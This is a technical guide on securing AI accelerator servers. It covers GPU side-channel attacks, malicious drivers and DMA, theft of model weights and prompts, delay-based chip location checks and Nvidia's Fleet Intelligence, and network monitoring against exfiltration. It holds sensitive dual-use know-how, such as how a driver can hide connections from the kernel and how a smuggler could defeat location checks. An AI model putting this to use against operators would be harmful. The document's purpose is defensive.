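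Researchers have recovered screen content through GPUs many times, and in the cases below the chip was genuine and the software was malicious. The earliest attacks read data that other programs had left in GPU memory, which GPUs did not erase when a program finished with it. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) introduced a way to reassemble images from this data and reports recovering parts of Chrome's address bar, tabs and page content. Mittal and colleagues note that the attacker needed no special privileges and could also recover lines of text from documents recently opened in Adobe Reader. In another attack they describe, researchers couldn't rebuild the images but could tell which website someone had visited if it was on a list prepared in advance. They identified most pages when they had collected their samples on the victim's own GPU, and nearly half when they had used a different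 one.

Erasing the memory stops these attacks, but newer ones don't read the victim's memory. Drawing a pixel can take slightly different amounts of time or power depending on its colour, so a program that makes the GPU process someone else's pixels can work out what they show. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) summarises Hot Pixels, an attack in which a web page embedded another site in a frame and applied a graphics filter to one pixel at a time. The page recovered images from the embedded site and parts of the user's browsing history in Chrome and Safari.

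GPU.zip, an attack of the same kind, relies on compression that GPUs apply to image data invisibly to software. Its discoverers explain on their Hertzbleed website that a malicious page could steal the username of a visitor logged in to Wikipedia. They tell most users not to worry, because most sensitive sites already block other sites from embedding them.

A malicious Android app can steal what other apps display, using an attack called Pixnapping. The app opens another app's screen, has the GPU blur selected pixels, and times how long that takes, as The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025) describes. It needs no permissions. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Google's Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones and Samsung's Galaxy S25, and one of them, Riccardo Paccagnella, compared it to letting any app take a screenshot of the others, according to ITPro's *This new Android attack could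 let hackers swipe 2FA codes*. The app could steal one-time login codes in about 30 seconds. Google released a patch in September 2025, but iTnews' *"Pixnapping" vulnerability lets Android apps steal 2FA codes in 30 seconds* reports that the researchers found a way around it two days later. Google then planned another fix for December. At that time, no GPU maker had publicly committed to fixing GPU.zip, the hardware leak that the attack relies on.

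*EyeSpy* (2026) shows that an app on a virtual-reality headset can infer where the wearer is looking. The headset draws only the area the wearer is looking at in full detail, so the GPU's workload changes as the eyes move, and ordinary apps can read the performance figures. *EyeSpy* also cites earlier work that used GPU measurements to find out which websites a user visited and the timing of keystrokes in password fields. Keystroke timing can narrow down a password, but it doesn't reveal which keys were pressed. *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation* (2026) lists several attacks that a web page can carry out remotely through WebGPU, the newer of the two browser interfaces that give pages access to the GPU.

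Attacks on the memory chips, such as GPUBreach, go further because they can expose everything in the card's memory, which on a workstation would include the displayed image. In August 2026 a newer attack, GPUThor, defeated error correction on Nvidia's workstation cards and gained administrator control of a host with an RTX A6000, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000 to Gain Host Root Access* (2026).

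Operators can deal with malicious software by installing updates, keeping untrusted programs off the GPU and turning on error correction, though GPUThor has weakened that last defence. None of these measures stops a malicious card from seeing the screen, because the card itself draws it. Someone who distrusts the accelerator in a workstation can connect the monitor to a different graphics processor, such as the one built into many CPUs, and set the desktop and browser to use it, so that the suspect card never receives the picture.

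### Files need the operating system

A disk stores numbered blocks, and the kernel maintains a separate index, the file system, that records which blocks make up each file. A malicious driver can ask the kernel for a file by name, and the kernel finds the blocks, reads them and decrypts them if necessary. The driver can also use passwords and access keys saved on the host to open network storage, so it can read every file there that the host is allowed to read.

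A chip acting alone has no such service. It has a few possible routes to files, and all of them are awkward:

- *Copies in memory.* Operating systems keep recently used files in spare host memory, called the file cache. Ladakis and colleagues named open documents in this cache as a target for future work. A chip could find them there only if the IOMMU exposed those pages, and it would get fragments without names.
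- *The disk itself.* A chip could in principle send its own commands to a disk over PCIe. It would have to do this without upsetting the operating system's use of the disk, and then make sense of the file system. PCIe switches can block such commands if Access Control Services (ACS) is on.
- *The kernel.* A chip that can write to kernel memory can plant code there and let that code fetch the files, as PCILeech, the DMA tool described earlier, can do on an unprotected host.

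The last of these is the most plausible because the operating system then handles the difficult steps. Mittal and colleagues describe two attacks that show how closely the chip and driver can work together. In one, researchers altered Nvidia's driver as the kernel loaded it, so that it gave an ordinary GPU program access to sensitive host memory. In the other, they combined malicious code with the microcode of a small processor inside the GPU, which let them reach any part of host memory. Both attacks required considerable control over the machine beforehand.

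Encryption of stored data (encryption at rest), which operators often cite in response to worries about stolen files, protects the data on a stolen disk. How much it protects against a spying component in a running machine depends on where the decryption happens.

A self-encrypting drive, like the B300's cache drives, decrypts data inside the drive once the host has unlocked it, so a chip that could command the drive would receive readable data. If the operating system does the decrypting, the same chip would get only encrypted blocks, but the key would be in host memory while the machine was running. Neither arrangement stops the driver, because the kernel gives it the decrypted file. The host has to decrypt any file it uses, so encryption protects a file from the driver only if the key never reaches the host, for example when a server stores backups that another machine has encrypted.

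A defender who distrusts the driver should check which files the host can open. Removing old datasets, unused network storage and long-lived access keys from an accelerator server protects better against a malicious driver than encrypting the server's disks.

### An AI server has different secrets to steal

All three thefts make sense on a workstation, where the user types passwords, reads private documents and looks at a monitor, often with one graphics card drawing everything. A rack server in a data centre usually has no keyboard or monitor attached, and the B300's GPUs have no port for a monitor.

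Administrators type on their own computers and log in over the network. Their keystrokes arrive encrypted, and the server's login program decrypts them in its own memory, so the keyboard buffer stays empty. The exception is the BMC's remote keyboard, which normally appears to the host as a USB keyboard. An administrator might use it to type an important password while repairing a server that won't start properly. The screen image in such a session usually comes from a basic graphics circuit attached to the BMC, so it isn't in the accelerators' memory.

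What the server does have is the data that makes AI companies valuable:

| Data | On a workstation | On an AI server | What the accelerator could read on the server without host access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | Keyboard buffer in host memory | Rare, mostly from the BMC's remote keyboard | None |
| Screen image | Graphics card's memory | Usually produced by the BMC | None |
| Model weights | Only if the user runs a model locally | On disk, then in accelerator memory | The part of the model loaded on it |
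| Training data | Seldom present in bulk | On disk or network storage, then in host and accelerator memory | Each batch as it arrives |
| User prompts and answers | The user's own text | Host memory and accelerator memory | Those it is processing |
| Credentials | Typed in, or saved by the browser | Host memory and configuration files | None, unless someone puts one in a prompt or the accelerator does the encryption |

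Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. They must be in accelerator memory in usable form while the model runs. Prompts reach the accelerator as tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn them back into text. The accelerator can therefore read the weights and prompts without a DMA attack, so the IOMMU, which protects the keyboard buffer and the file cache, does not protect them.

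Compromised firmware that could read the accelerator's memory would still have to identify which parts held text, and the layout depends on the software that runs the model. Model weights are easier to identify because they fill most of the memory and hardly change, but they are far larger than a keystroke log and so harder to send out unnoticed.

An AI server may hold access keys for storage, databases and other servers. These credentials are normally in host memory and files that the accelerator never handles, and the IOMMU separates them from the chip. They are a natural target for a malicious driver because they are tiny and may give access to the rest of the network. A defender worried mainly about the driver should protect them first. If the chip is the main worry, the data already on it needs the most attention, and protecting keystrokes is less urgent.

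Data that a cloud customer leaves on an accelerator may also be exposed to the next customer who uses it. Mittal and colleagues report experiments in which researchers left data in a GPU's memory from one virtual machine, destroyed that machine, and recovered the data from a new one. This worked with error correction off. With it on, resetting the GPU cleared the memory as a side effect, but data could still pass between users when nobody reset the GPU. The experiments involved no malicious chip or driver. They are old, so they don't show how current accelerators behave, but an operator can repeat them by writing a known pattern to GPU memory and looking for it as the next user. Mittal and colleagues recommend erasing memory when a program releases it instead of when the next program allocates it, because an administrator can read the memory over PCIe without allocating any.

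## Check whether and how the accelerator reports its location

An accelerator's location is a much smaller secret than a model's weights, and software can reveal it without reading any files or host memory. Any program that connects to an internet server reveals its network address to that server, and commercial databases match addresses to countries and often to cities. An operator can mask the address by routing traffic through a VPN or other relay in another country. It is much harder to fake a location that is checked by timing an encrypted exchange with the chip itself to the millisecond.

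Some US lawmakers want location checks because of smuggling. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but a buyer in a third country can pass them on. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the government has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

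### A random number, a signature and a clock

For a delay-based location check, the manufacturer or an auditor needs "landmark servers", whose positions it knows for certain. A check goes like this:

1. The landmark server generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, sends it to the host and starts a clock.
2. Software on the host passes the number to the accelerator, which normally has no network connection of its own.
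3. The accelerator signs the number with a private key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip.
4. The host sends the signature back, and the server stops the clock.
5. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip, then converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows which chip answered, or at least which chip's key signed the answer.

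Recent Nvidia accelerators can already do the signing, because attestation uses the same kind of exchange. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the nonce among the attestation results. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that commercial applications already use the technology and that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips worked.

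This kind of location check therefore needs no secret circuit, but it does need a driver, agent or other program on the host to pass the number to the chip and carry the answer back.

### Turning time into distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 ms after the server sends its request, the signal had at most 5 ms for each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The maximum distance is therefore 100 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. An extra delay of 2 ms would raise the round-trip time to 12 ms and the maximum distance to 1,200 km.

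| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The last column assumes radio signals, which travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre. An operator with a private microwave link could place the accelerator farther away than the fibre figure allows. Building such a link across a sea or a border would be expensive and conspicuous, but a cautious verifier would still use the larger distance.

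The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it knows the shortest time the chip could need. If it subtracts too much, the chip will appear nearer than it is.

For export controls, a loose limit on a chip's location is often enough. Grunewald's example is a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The island of Hainan, the nearest part of China's main territory, is roughly 2,000 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A reply from Hainan would take at least 20 ms through fibre, or about 13 ms by radio, so a chip that answers in 8 ms can't be there.

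Locations closer to China are harder to verify, and the check depends heavily on having a server nearby. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* includes a case study on Japan and China. Fukuoka, in south-western Japan, is about 900 km from both Tokyo and Shanghai. Suppose a chip in Fukuoka answers a server in Tokyo in 18 ms because the cables take a long route. The limit is then 1,800 km, which just includes Shanghai, so the test can't tell whether the chip is in Fukuoka or Shanghai. A second server in Fukuoka would rule out Shanghai, because the chip would answer it within a few milliseconds.

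To place a chip within 20 miles (32 km) of a landmark server, for example, the verifier would need the reply in about a third of a millisecond. The server would have to be near the data centre, and there could be almost no other delay. The verifier would locate most chips much less precisely.

### Delays, relays and copied keys

Whoever controls the host can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so delay can make the chip seem farther away but not nearer. Someone hiding a chip in Shanghai can't use delay to make it appear to be in Singapore, but can make the result inconclusive. Network congestion can also make an honest operator's result inconclusive.

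How the verifier treats an inconclusive result matters more than the arithmetic. If a slow reply has no consequences, a smuggler can avoid detection by delaying every reply. Treating slow replies as suspicious would force innocent operators to explain their network problems to an auditor, and would let anyone who can interfere with their traffic cast suspicion on them. Repeating the test and keeping only the fastest reply helps with ordinary congestion.

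Relaying doesn't help the smuggler either. A company could move a chip from Malaysia to Beijing and leave a computer in Malaysia to forward the server's number and return the signed answer. The relay hides the chip's network address, but the signal still has to reach Beijing and come back. From a server in Singapore, about 4,500 km from Beijing, that round trip takes at least 45 ms in fibre. This is the main advantage of timing the reply over looking up a network address, which the same relay would defeat.

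Someone who extracted the chip's private key could defeat the check by having an ordinary computer beside the landmark server sign the numbers immediately while the chip ran in another country. The chip is designed to keep the key inside, but a smuggler would have physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with such access could potentially extract the key.

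Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint, a set of measurable traits of the individual chip, instead of by a key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. That is promising, but telling apart a few chips in a laboratory is much easier than doing so for hundreds of thousands in data centres with different temperatures and workloads.

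Even a perfect check locates only the chip, not the people using it. A company can rent accelerators abroad and use them over the network without importing any, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent sends

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, receives data from an agent that the customer's administrator installs on each GPU server with Linux's normal package tools, or with the Helm installer on a Kubernetes cluster. The administrator then enrols the machine by giving the agent a token and the address of the server it should report to. Nvidia's *Usage* documents this step and requires the address to use HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. It also documents an unenrol command, which deletes the credentials and reporting addresses so that the agent stops sending data.

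By default, the agent sends the following:

| Data | Default interval |
|---|---|
| Metrics, such as power, temperature, load and memory use | Every minute |
| Events and errors, and the results of health checks | Every minute |
| Inventory of the machine | Every hour |
| Signed measurements from the GPU (attestation) | Every 24 hours |

NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives these intervals and lists a separate switch for each kind of data. An administrator can also turn off individual monitoring components or send the traffic through a proxy. According to NVIDIA's *Settings*, the company's service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the period.

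According to its README (NVIDIA, 2026), the agent also monitors CPU, disk and network use, driver versions and containers. It can report the machine's network interfaces and unique identifiers. None of this includes documents, prompts or keystrokes, and NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data.

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that the service analyses the original text of kernel messages about GPU errors. These messages can name the program that was running, which some operators would rather keep private. An operator can check for this by having the agent write a sample to a local file and reading it.

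Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the agent can't disable a GPU. Its configuration options include a way to inject faults for testing, which is off by default and should stay off. Jacobs's claim covers the agent, not the firmware inside the GPU, which attestation can't prove harmless.

Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper, Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, but it identifies them from unsigned reports by software on the host, which an administrator could falsify. This is a serious gap for catching smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS, which traced $13.4 million worth of chips through regional trade routes. Those chips were A100s, H100s and models built on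 the AD102 processor, all from generations that Fleet Intelligence can't attest. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could add attestation for at least Hopper.

The release notes for versions 1.8 and 1.9 also mention an "out-of-band" collector and more than one type of agent. Out-of-band management normally goes through the BMC. An operator who has checked only the host agent should also ask whether anyone has installed the out-of-band collector, and what it sends.

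### Nvidia demonstrated a location check but documents no release

In December 2025, press reports disagreed about whether Nvidia could already locate its chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimated a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with the company's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* said the software's accuracy was similar to a network-address lookup's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* said Nvidia had only demonstrated the software confidentially. Wccftech reported that an initial rollout to customers was beginning, while Jacobs wrote that Nvidia had already rolled it out and that it could pinpoint each GPU.

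Nvidia's own publications support the more cautious version. In its December announcement, Nvidia said it "is developing" the monitoring software, so customers didn't yet have it. When the service became generally available in May 2026, Nvidia described it as covering inventory, health reports and attestation, with no location check based on timing. Nvidia doesn't announce one in the release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 either.

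The service has location fields for machines and for "compute zones", which are groups of machines at one site. An administrator can enter the compute zone when enrolling a machine. A zone entered this way doesn't prove where the machine is.

Nvidia could still time its customers' connections without telling them, because the server can do the timing by itself. Since version 1.5, the service has measured the delay in data arriving from the agents, which Nvidia says is for monitoring performance and finding faults. These measurements could give a rough idea of how far away a host is, but they can't identify the chip there unless the service ties them to a signature from the GPU.

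### From an option to a condition of business

Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service, but during 2026 it began requiring some customers to enrol. Bloomberg reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware, summarizing that report, says enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

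On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Nvidia described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

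Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and didn't explain how the company would verify a location, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. Customers can request an inventory report that Nvidia signs digitally, which would be useful in an audit, but the signature doesn't prove that a location entered by the customer is correct.

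Some customers will probably accept the requirement readily. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would install the tool if that helped get its customers approved for GPUs. Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and denied that the company had knowingly diverted any (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

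### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS says these could include periodic location checks through a server, export certificates or authentication software. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

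The bill does not specify a technology. The Commerce Department would set the standards, and periodic physical inspections would be one option, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. ASF and GeoComply expect location checks to be the main method, but GeoComply sells location-checking technology and has an interest in that outcome. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says on-site audits would protect offline sites, and that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips were.

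Nvidia has campaigned against backdoors and kill switches in chips. CAIS Action Fund supports the bill, and its *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause doesn't ban those mechanisms. It also covers only mechanisms that hinder the chip, so it wouldn't apply to one that secretly collected data.

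The bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House when ASF and GeoComply wrote their report. As of Huang's hearing on 3 December 2026, it still had bipartisan support but was not law. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is therefore the company's own policy.

### Five tests for telling disclosed reporting from a backdoor

A location report can be legitimate monitoring or covert surveillance, and the data may look the same in both cases. The difference is in what the owner knows and controls, which an operator can check with five questions:

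| Test | Fleet Intelligence as an option | Fleet Intelligence as a condition of business |
|---|---|---|
| *Consent:* did the owner knowingly turn it on? | Yes, an administrator installs the agent and enrols each machine | The administrator still does this, but under commercial pressure |
| *Inspectable code:* can the owner read what it does? | Yes for the agent, no for Nvidia's cloud service or the GPU's firmware | The same |
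| *Known destination:* does the owner know where the data goes? | Yes, the administrator enters the address | The same |
| *Known content:* does the owner know what it sends? | Yes, from the documentation, the source code and a local sample | Mostly, but Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify location |
| *Ability to refuse:* can the owner say no? | Yes, without losing the GPUs' normal functions | Technically yes, but a neocloud may lose its supply of new chips |

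A covert backdoor would fail all five. Fleet Intelligence passed them when it was optional, though nobody outside Nvidia can inspect the service it reports to.

The new requirement mostly changes the last answer. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia's chips can't easily refuse, so its consent means less than it did. But the neocloud still knows the agent is there and can read the agent's code, so the reporting is not a backdoor even though it is compulsory. It is more like a lease that lets the landlord inspect the property. An operator who objects has a commercial or political dispute with Nvidia, which searching the chip for hidden circuits won't resolve.

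Consent is less clear for the neocloud's customers. A company that rents GPUs by the hour didn't install the agent and may not know that it reports on the rented machines. The data describes the hardware, but a minute-by-minute record of GPU load can show when a customer is training a model and roughly how large the job is. Customers who care about this can ask their provider.

The tests also work on software that nobody intended as spyware. The keylogger in HP's audio drivers sent nothing over the network, but it failed the tests for consent and known content because users did not know it was recording their keystrokes. A location reporter inside an accelerator driver would fail for the same reasons, even if the manufacturer used the data only to find smuggled chips.

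Reading the agent's published source code helps only if the installed program matches it. An operator with strict requirements should therefore build the agent from the source or compare the installed program with the source, and repeat this after updates.

### What an operator would see on the network

With the default settings, the operator should see the host open HTTPS connections to the address the administrator entered. The host sends small exports every minute and the inventory every hour, and it performs an attestation exchange once a day. Encryption hides the contents from an ordinary network monitor, but not the destination, the timing or the amount of data.

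In a delay-based location check, a server would instead send the host a small number, and the host would return a short signed reply as soon as the GPU had produced it. To limit the GPU's possible location tightly, a verifier would repeat this several times and probably use servers in several cities. An operator who sees short exchanges with a group of unfamiliar addresses should find out which program on the host is responsible.

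To separate the agent's traffic from everything else, the operator can record the machine's network traffic on a normal day, then unenrol the machine, stop the agent and record another day. Any connections to Nvidia that continue can't be due to Fleet Intelligence, though they may have an innocent cause, such as a program looking for updates. Finding no such connections is weaker evidence, because a covert reporter could wait for months or hide its data in traffic that the operator expects.

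The agent can also serve its data to other monitoring tools on the local network. By default it uses a local socket that only administrators can open. If someone switches it to a network port, anyone who can connect to that port could read details of the machine, so the port should never be reachable from the internet.

### What happens when a chip is offline

An offline chip can't receive the random number, so a delay-based check returns nothing. The verifier can't tell whether the machine is broken, switched off, air-gapped or smuggled. This is why the Chip Security Act's supporters emphasise on-site audits, and why Nvidia's visits to customers matter more than its software at offline sites.

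Fleet Intelligence marks a machine that stops reporting as offline and records when it detected this. Customers can have the service remove machines after a long absence, but this is off by default, and removed machines still appear in inventory reports. Nvidia's documentation describes no effect on the GPU, so the GPU should keep working when the agent can't reach its server. An operator can check this by disconnecting a test machine and running a normal workload on it.

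For sites without a network, the agent has an offline mode that writes its measurements to files, which someone can carry to an auditor. The files can show what hardware the host reported and how it was running. They can't put a limit on the host's distance from any known location, because no landmark server timed its reply.

The operator of an air-gapped host can therefore be fairly confident that its accelerators aren't reporting their location, whatever their firmware contains. On a connected host, that confidence depends on knowing every program that can reach the internet and every address it contacts.

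## Watch the network for data leaving the host

A defender can watch a server's network traffic to see which addresses it contacts. This works even when nobody knows which component is compromised, because every component sends data out through the same few ports.

### Four ways out of an AI server

| Route | What could use it | Where a defender can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network card | The driver, an agent or any other program on the host | The switch or firewall at the other end of the cable |
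| Network card that reads accelerator memory directly | The accelerator, or host software that sets up the transfer | The cluster network's switches, and any gateway to other networks |
| BMC port | The BMC's firmware, or an intruder who controls the BMC | The management network's switch or firewall |
| Permitted telemetry and updates | Anything that can change what an approved program sends | A relay that the operator runs, and traffic records for each destination |

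Most software would send data out through the ordinary network card. On the B300, this means the two BlueField-3 units and the on-board Ethernet port, and data could leave unnoticed through any of them that the operator doesn't monitor. Unused ports should have no cable.

Traffic that goes straight from accelerator memory to a ConnectX-8 card bypasses the host's firewall, so the defender has to watch it from the cluster network. That network may use InfiniBand, a type of network for large computing clusters, which ordinary internet firewalls can't inspect. Its switches count the data passing through each port, but servers exchange so much data during training that a theft would hardly change the count. It is more useful to check whether the cluster network connects to anything outside, and to monitor the gateway if it does.

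The US cyber-defence agency CISA (2023) warns that operators often overlook a BMC's passwords, firmware updates and network separation. Attackers can use BMC firmware to control a server "while bypassing traditional security tools", according to Neal Ziring of the NSA (2023). CISA and the NSA recommend putting BMC connections on a separate virtual network. NVIDIA acknowledges that BMCs often run outside normal security monitoring.

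Many operators haven't followed this advice. The Israeli security firm Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the internet (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). Nearly 25,000 of them gave out data derived from a password to visitors who hadn't logged in. Some servers let the BMC share a network port with the host, so operators should check that setting before assuming that all BMC traffic uses its own cable.

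Permitted traffic is the hardest to monitor because the firewall lets it through. It includes software updates, time synchronisation, error reports and services such as Fleet Intelligence.

### Why the monitor belongs outside the host

A program that lists a Linux server's open connections gets them from the kernel. A malicious driver runs in the kernel, so it can remove an entry before the program receives it. It can also change log files and hide packets from software that records traffic. Security software on the host has the same weakness because it also relies on the kernel. If a malicious chip passed data directly to a network card over PCIe, the kernel might have no record of the transfer.

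A switch at the other end of the cable counts the data that arrives, whatever the host reports. Many switches can also copy the traffic to a separate recording machine. A network tap, a small device fitted into the cable, also copies the traffic but doesn't rely on the switch's software.

Host records are still useful because switch records don't show which program opened a connection. The operator should collect both and compare them. Traffic that the switch recorded but the host didn't is one of the strongest warning signs. Direct transfers from accelerator memory and a BMC sharing the host's port can also cause this mismatch, so an investigator should rule them out first.

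The recording machine needs its own administrator accounts. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) warns against sharing a login server between the management network and the operational network, because an intruder who takes over that server can cross from one network to the other. Nobody should administer the recording machine from the AI server, where a malicious driver could read the password.

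An operator who distrusts the accelerator's manufacturer also needs at least one network monitoring point from another supplier. Nvidia, for example, makes the B300's GPUs and its ConnectX and BlueField cards, and it sells network switches. A firewall running on a BlueField card can protect the server from a malicious driver that someone else planted, but it doesn't provide independent evidence about Nvidia.

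### What a speed limit can stop

The time needed to send stolen data is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. The table compares a 1 Gbit/s connection, the speed of the B300's BMC port, with one limited to 10 kbit/s. The times don't account for the extra data that network protocols add.

| Stolen data | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Less than a microsecond | 0.03 seconds |
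| A signed location reply | About 100 bytes | Less than a microsecond | 0.08 seconds |
| Eight hours of typing at 5 bytes a second | 144 kB | 1 millisecond | 2 minutes |
| One 200 kB screenshot a minute for eight hours | 96 MB | 0.8 seconds | 21 hours |
| One million user prompts of 2 kB each | 2 GB | 16 seconds | 19 days |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 25 years |

The typing figure assumes about 60 words a minute without a break, so a real day's typing would produce less data. At 10 kbit/s, sending one working day's compressed screenshots would take nearly all of the following 24 hours.

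The size of the stolen data also affects whether anyone notices. Suppose a server normally sends 1 GB a day to the outside. Sending 1 TB of weights in a day would multiply that by about a thousand. The screenshots would add almost 10%, which a careful operator might spot. Eight hours of keystrokes would add about 0.014%, far less than normal daily variation.

Limits on volume therefore protect model weights well, but they do almost nothing to protect passwords or an accelerator's location. Protecting those depends on controlling which destinations the server can reach. Volume limits partly protect prompts and documents, because a slow connection would limit how many a thief could take but wouldn't protect any particular one.

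### Block everything, then allow named destinations

The first step is to block all outbound traffic at the outside firewall except the connections the server needs. NIST, the US standards agency, includes this rule in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. *SC-7 (05) Boundary Protection* on myctrl.tools also covers inbound traffic and allows only essential, approved connections.

An AI server usually needs fewer outside connections than its software tries to make. An internal mirror can supply software updates, internal servers can provide time and DNS, and an internal relay can forward telemetry. If the server runs a model for customers, a gateway can handle their requests so that the server never connects directly to their computers. For each remaining destination, the operator should record who requested it, what it is for and when to review it.

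A rule that allows traffic to an IP address may permit more services than the operator intended, because large cloud and content-delivery companies often serve many customers from the same address. A proxy, which makes connections on the server's behalf, can check the service's name as well as its address. If the operator also controls an account at the destination, the proxy or the destination may be able to limit the server to that account.

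The next step is to log two kinds of records on a separate machine:

- *DNS queries.* DNS is the system that turns names, such as a company's web address, into numerical addresses. Its log lists the names that the server looked up.
- *Traffic flows.* A flow record gives the addresses at both ends of a connection, when it began and ended, and how much data went each way.

A program can bypass the DNS log by using an outside DNS service, so the firewall should block those services and send all DNS queries to an internal one. A program that already knows an IP address makes no DNS query, but its connection still appears in the flow records.

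Blocked connection attempts deserve as much attention as successful ones. If an accelerator driver repeatedly tries to reach an undocumented address, the operator knows which machine to investigate, even if every attempt is blocked.

Operators also need to test the rules. NIST's control on exfiltration requires an organisation to prevent it and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses, according to the text published by Open Security Architecture. A simple test sends a harmless file to an unapproved address that the operator owns. The operator runs it from the host, the BMC's network and the cluster network, because a test from the host alone would check only one of the four routes. Each attempt should fail and raise an alarm.

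NIST is also adapting its general controls to AI, including the protection of model weights, in a project it now calls Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. The guidance is still in development, but operators don't need to wait for it because the existing rules on outbound traffic apply to AI servers.

### What encryption hides and what inspection costs

As with Fleet Intelligence, an outside monitor can still see the destination, volume and timing of most encrypted outbound traffic, and usually the name of the service. This is often enough to check whether a management agent's traffic matches its documented schedule.

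An operator can see the content of the traffic with an inspecting proxy, which decrypts the traffic, checks it, and encrypts it again before sending it on. The host must trust the proxy's certificate. Inspection can catch, for example, an agent that sends full error logs when the operator expected only temperatures, or an update program that uploads a list of files.

Decrypting traffic at a proxy has drawbacks. The proxy holds passwords and private data in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. Programs that accept only their manufacturer's certificate stop working unless the operator exempts them. Decrypting fast connections takes expensive equipment. On a server that customers rent, inspection may expose their data to the provider.

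Inspection also reveals little if the sender encrypted the data separately before putting it into the connection, because the proxy can't remove that encryption. Blocking unexpected content works better than trying to recognise stolen data. For telemetry, the operator can run a relay that accepts only documented fields, such as temperature and load, checks that each value is plausible, and writes a new message for the outside service. Signed attestation reports have to pass through unchanged, because any change would invalidate the signature.

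Most operators do best to reduce the number of destinations the server can reach, then inspect traffic to the few that remain. Inspection adds little on a server that can reach only one internal relay, but it may be worthwhile if the server has to contact an outside service that handles confidential data.

### Record normal traffic and investigate departures

A baseline is a record of normal traffic. For each destination, it should include the daily volume, the number of connections and their usual times. The recording should cover a complete training job or a typical week of serving users, plus a software update and a backup. A second recording with no jobs running is especially useful, because an idle server should contact very few addresses.

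If the server was already compromised when the operator recorded the baseline, the baseline will include the stolen data's traffic. The operator therefore needs a documented reason for every destination, even one the server has contacted daily for a year.

Most departures from the baseline have an innocent cause:

| Departure | Common innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new destination | An update that changed the address of a service | Which program opened the connection, and the manufacturer's documentation |
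| Much more outbound data | A backup, or a copy of a model going to another site | The job schedule, and who approved the copy |
| Traffic from an idle server | Telemetry or a search for updates | Whether the timing and destination match the documented settings |
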